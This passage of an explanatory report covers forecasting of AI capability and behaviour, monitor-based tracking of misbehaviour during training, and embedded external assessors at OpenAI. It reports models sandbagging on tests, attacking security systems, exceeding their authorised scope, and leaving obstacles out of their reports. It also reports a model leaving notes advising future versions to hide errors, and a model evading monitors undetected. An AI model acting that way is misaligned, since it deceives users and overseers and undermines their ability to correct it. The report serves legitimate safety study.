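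If OpenAI had used a checkpoint to forecast a large gain in biology, Sequitur's tests would have supported the forecast and OpenAI's own tests would have counted against it. A developer therefore has to specify which test a forecast is for, and should not treat one accurate prediction as evidence about biological risk as a whole.

Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and did worse on them than it could have. That would explain why the tests gave such different results, and the card reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. But the tests also measure different skills, so the disagreement alone doesn't show that the model held back.

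OpenAI also placed GPT-6.2 Astra on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is close to a capability trend curve. Mowshowitz thought there were too few points to tell whether Astra was on the trend or above it. The gap between Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the index was small, although OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement and Sol had not. A developer who projected only the general index could have failed to predict that Astra would reach that level.

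To begin preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold for biology, OpenAI has been developing four scenarios to analyse in more detail. This is a practical but qualitative use of projection.

### When behaviour gets worse as capability rises

A model's behaviour is harder to project than its capability. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and also behaved better on most of OpenAI's tests. In one test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol.

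On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This was one of the main areas where OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra to be an improvement, and anyone who extended that trend would have expected the next version to behave better still.

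GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI also found that the model had become easier to manipulate into answering forbidden requests, and adjusted the model's refusals to partly correct this.

Behaviour can change direction like this because it depends heavily on what the developer rewards. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from pretraining to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. A later run with different tasks or graders may lose that improvement even if it makes the model better at hacking or programming, and a capability curve would not show such changes.

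Behaviour can also change within a single training run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

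OpenAI tracks misbehaviour directly by counting monitor flags across the steps of reinforcement learning, according to its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026). It uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. The counts also show how misbehaviour changes as an unfinished model trains, but their accuracy depends on how much the monitors miss.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tasks at one checkpoint, and the monitors catch 80% of the cases. At a later checkpoint it misbehaves in 3% of tasks, but the monitors catch only 40%. The share of tasks flagged falls from 1.6% to 1.2%, so the model seems to be improving even though it misbehaves more often. This is a real risk because GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors,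 Astra could underperform on a test without being detected. Overall, though, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions.

A model that is aware of being tested can look less safe in the test than it is in real use. OpenAI found that models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were useful for comparing models. They were less reliable as estimates of how often a model would misbehave after release.

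### What outside assessors can now examine

Until recently, outside groups often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model.

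In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the account by UA.News describe what each group can examine:

| Assessor | Access to unfinished or unreleased models | Main restriction |
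|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected unreleased models and training checkpoints, which it can question | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Relevant checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only this run in the first phase |
| Transluce | Selected unreleased models | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | Models during training runs, including their internal workings | Work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

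The assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and none of the four groups is responsible for predicting how good a model will be at cyberattacks or biology. METR may come closest to producing an independent curve from an unfinished model, because it can sample several checkpoints from one run, along with records of the model's behaviour and the monitors' flags. But data from one run can't show whether the next run would follow the same pattern.

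Critics say the access is much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

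How much time researchers have also matters. Apollo's team of six has four months. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

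In October 2026, Anthropic announced a deal that would give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, with exceptions including the design of its models, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

In early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed in public about how much of the training Apollo could examine. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole scope as part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the assessors could examine the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused (Infobae, *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*, 2026).

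The restriction matters because one of Apollo's tasks is to judge whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers. If the behaviour began in a stage that Apollo can't examine, later checkpoints might show the behaviour but not its cause. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo will probably have to report that its findings are inconclusive.

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and the other on evaluations, internal use and the detection of subversion. By early December, neither had a publication date. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess.
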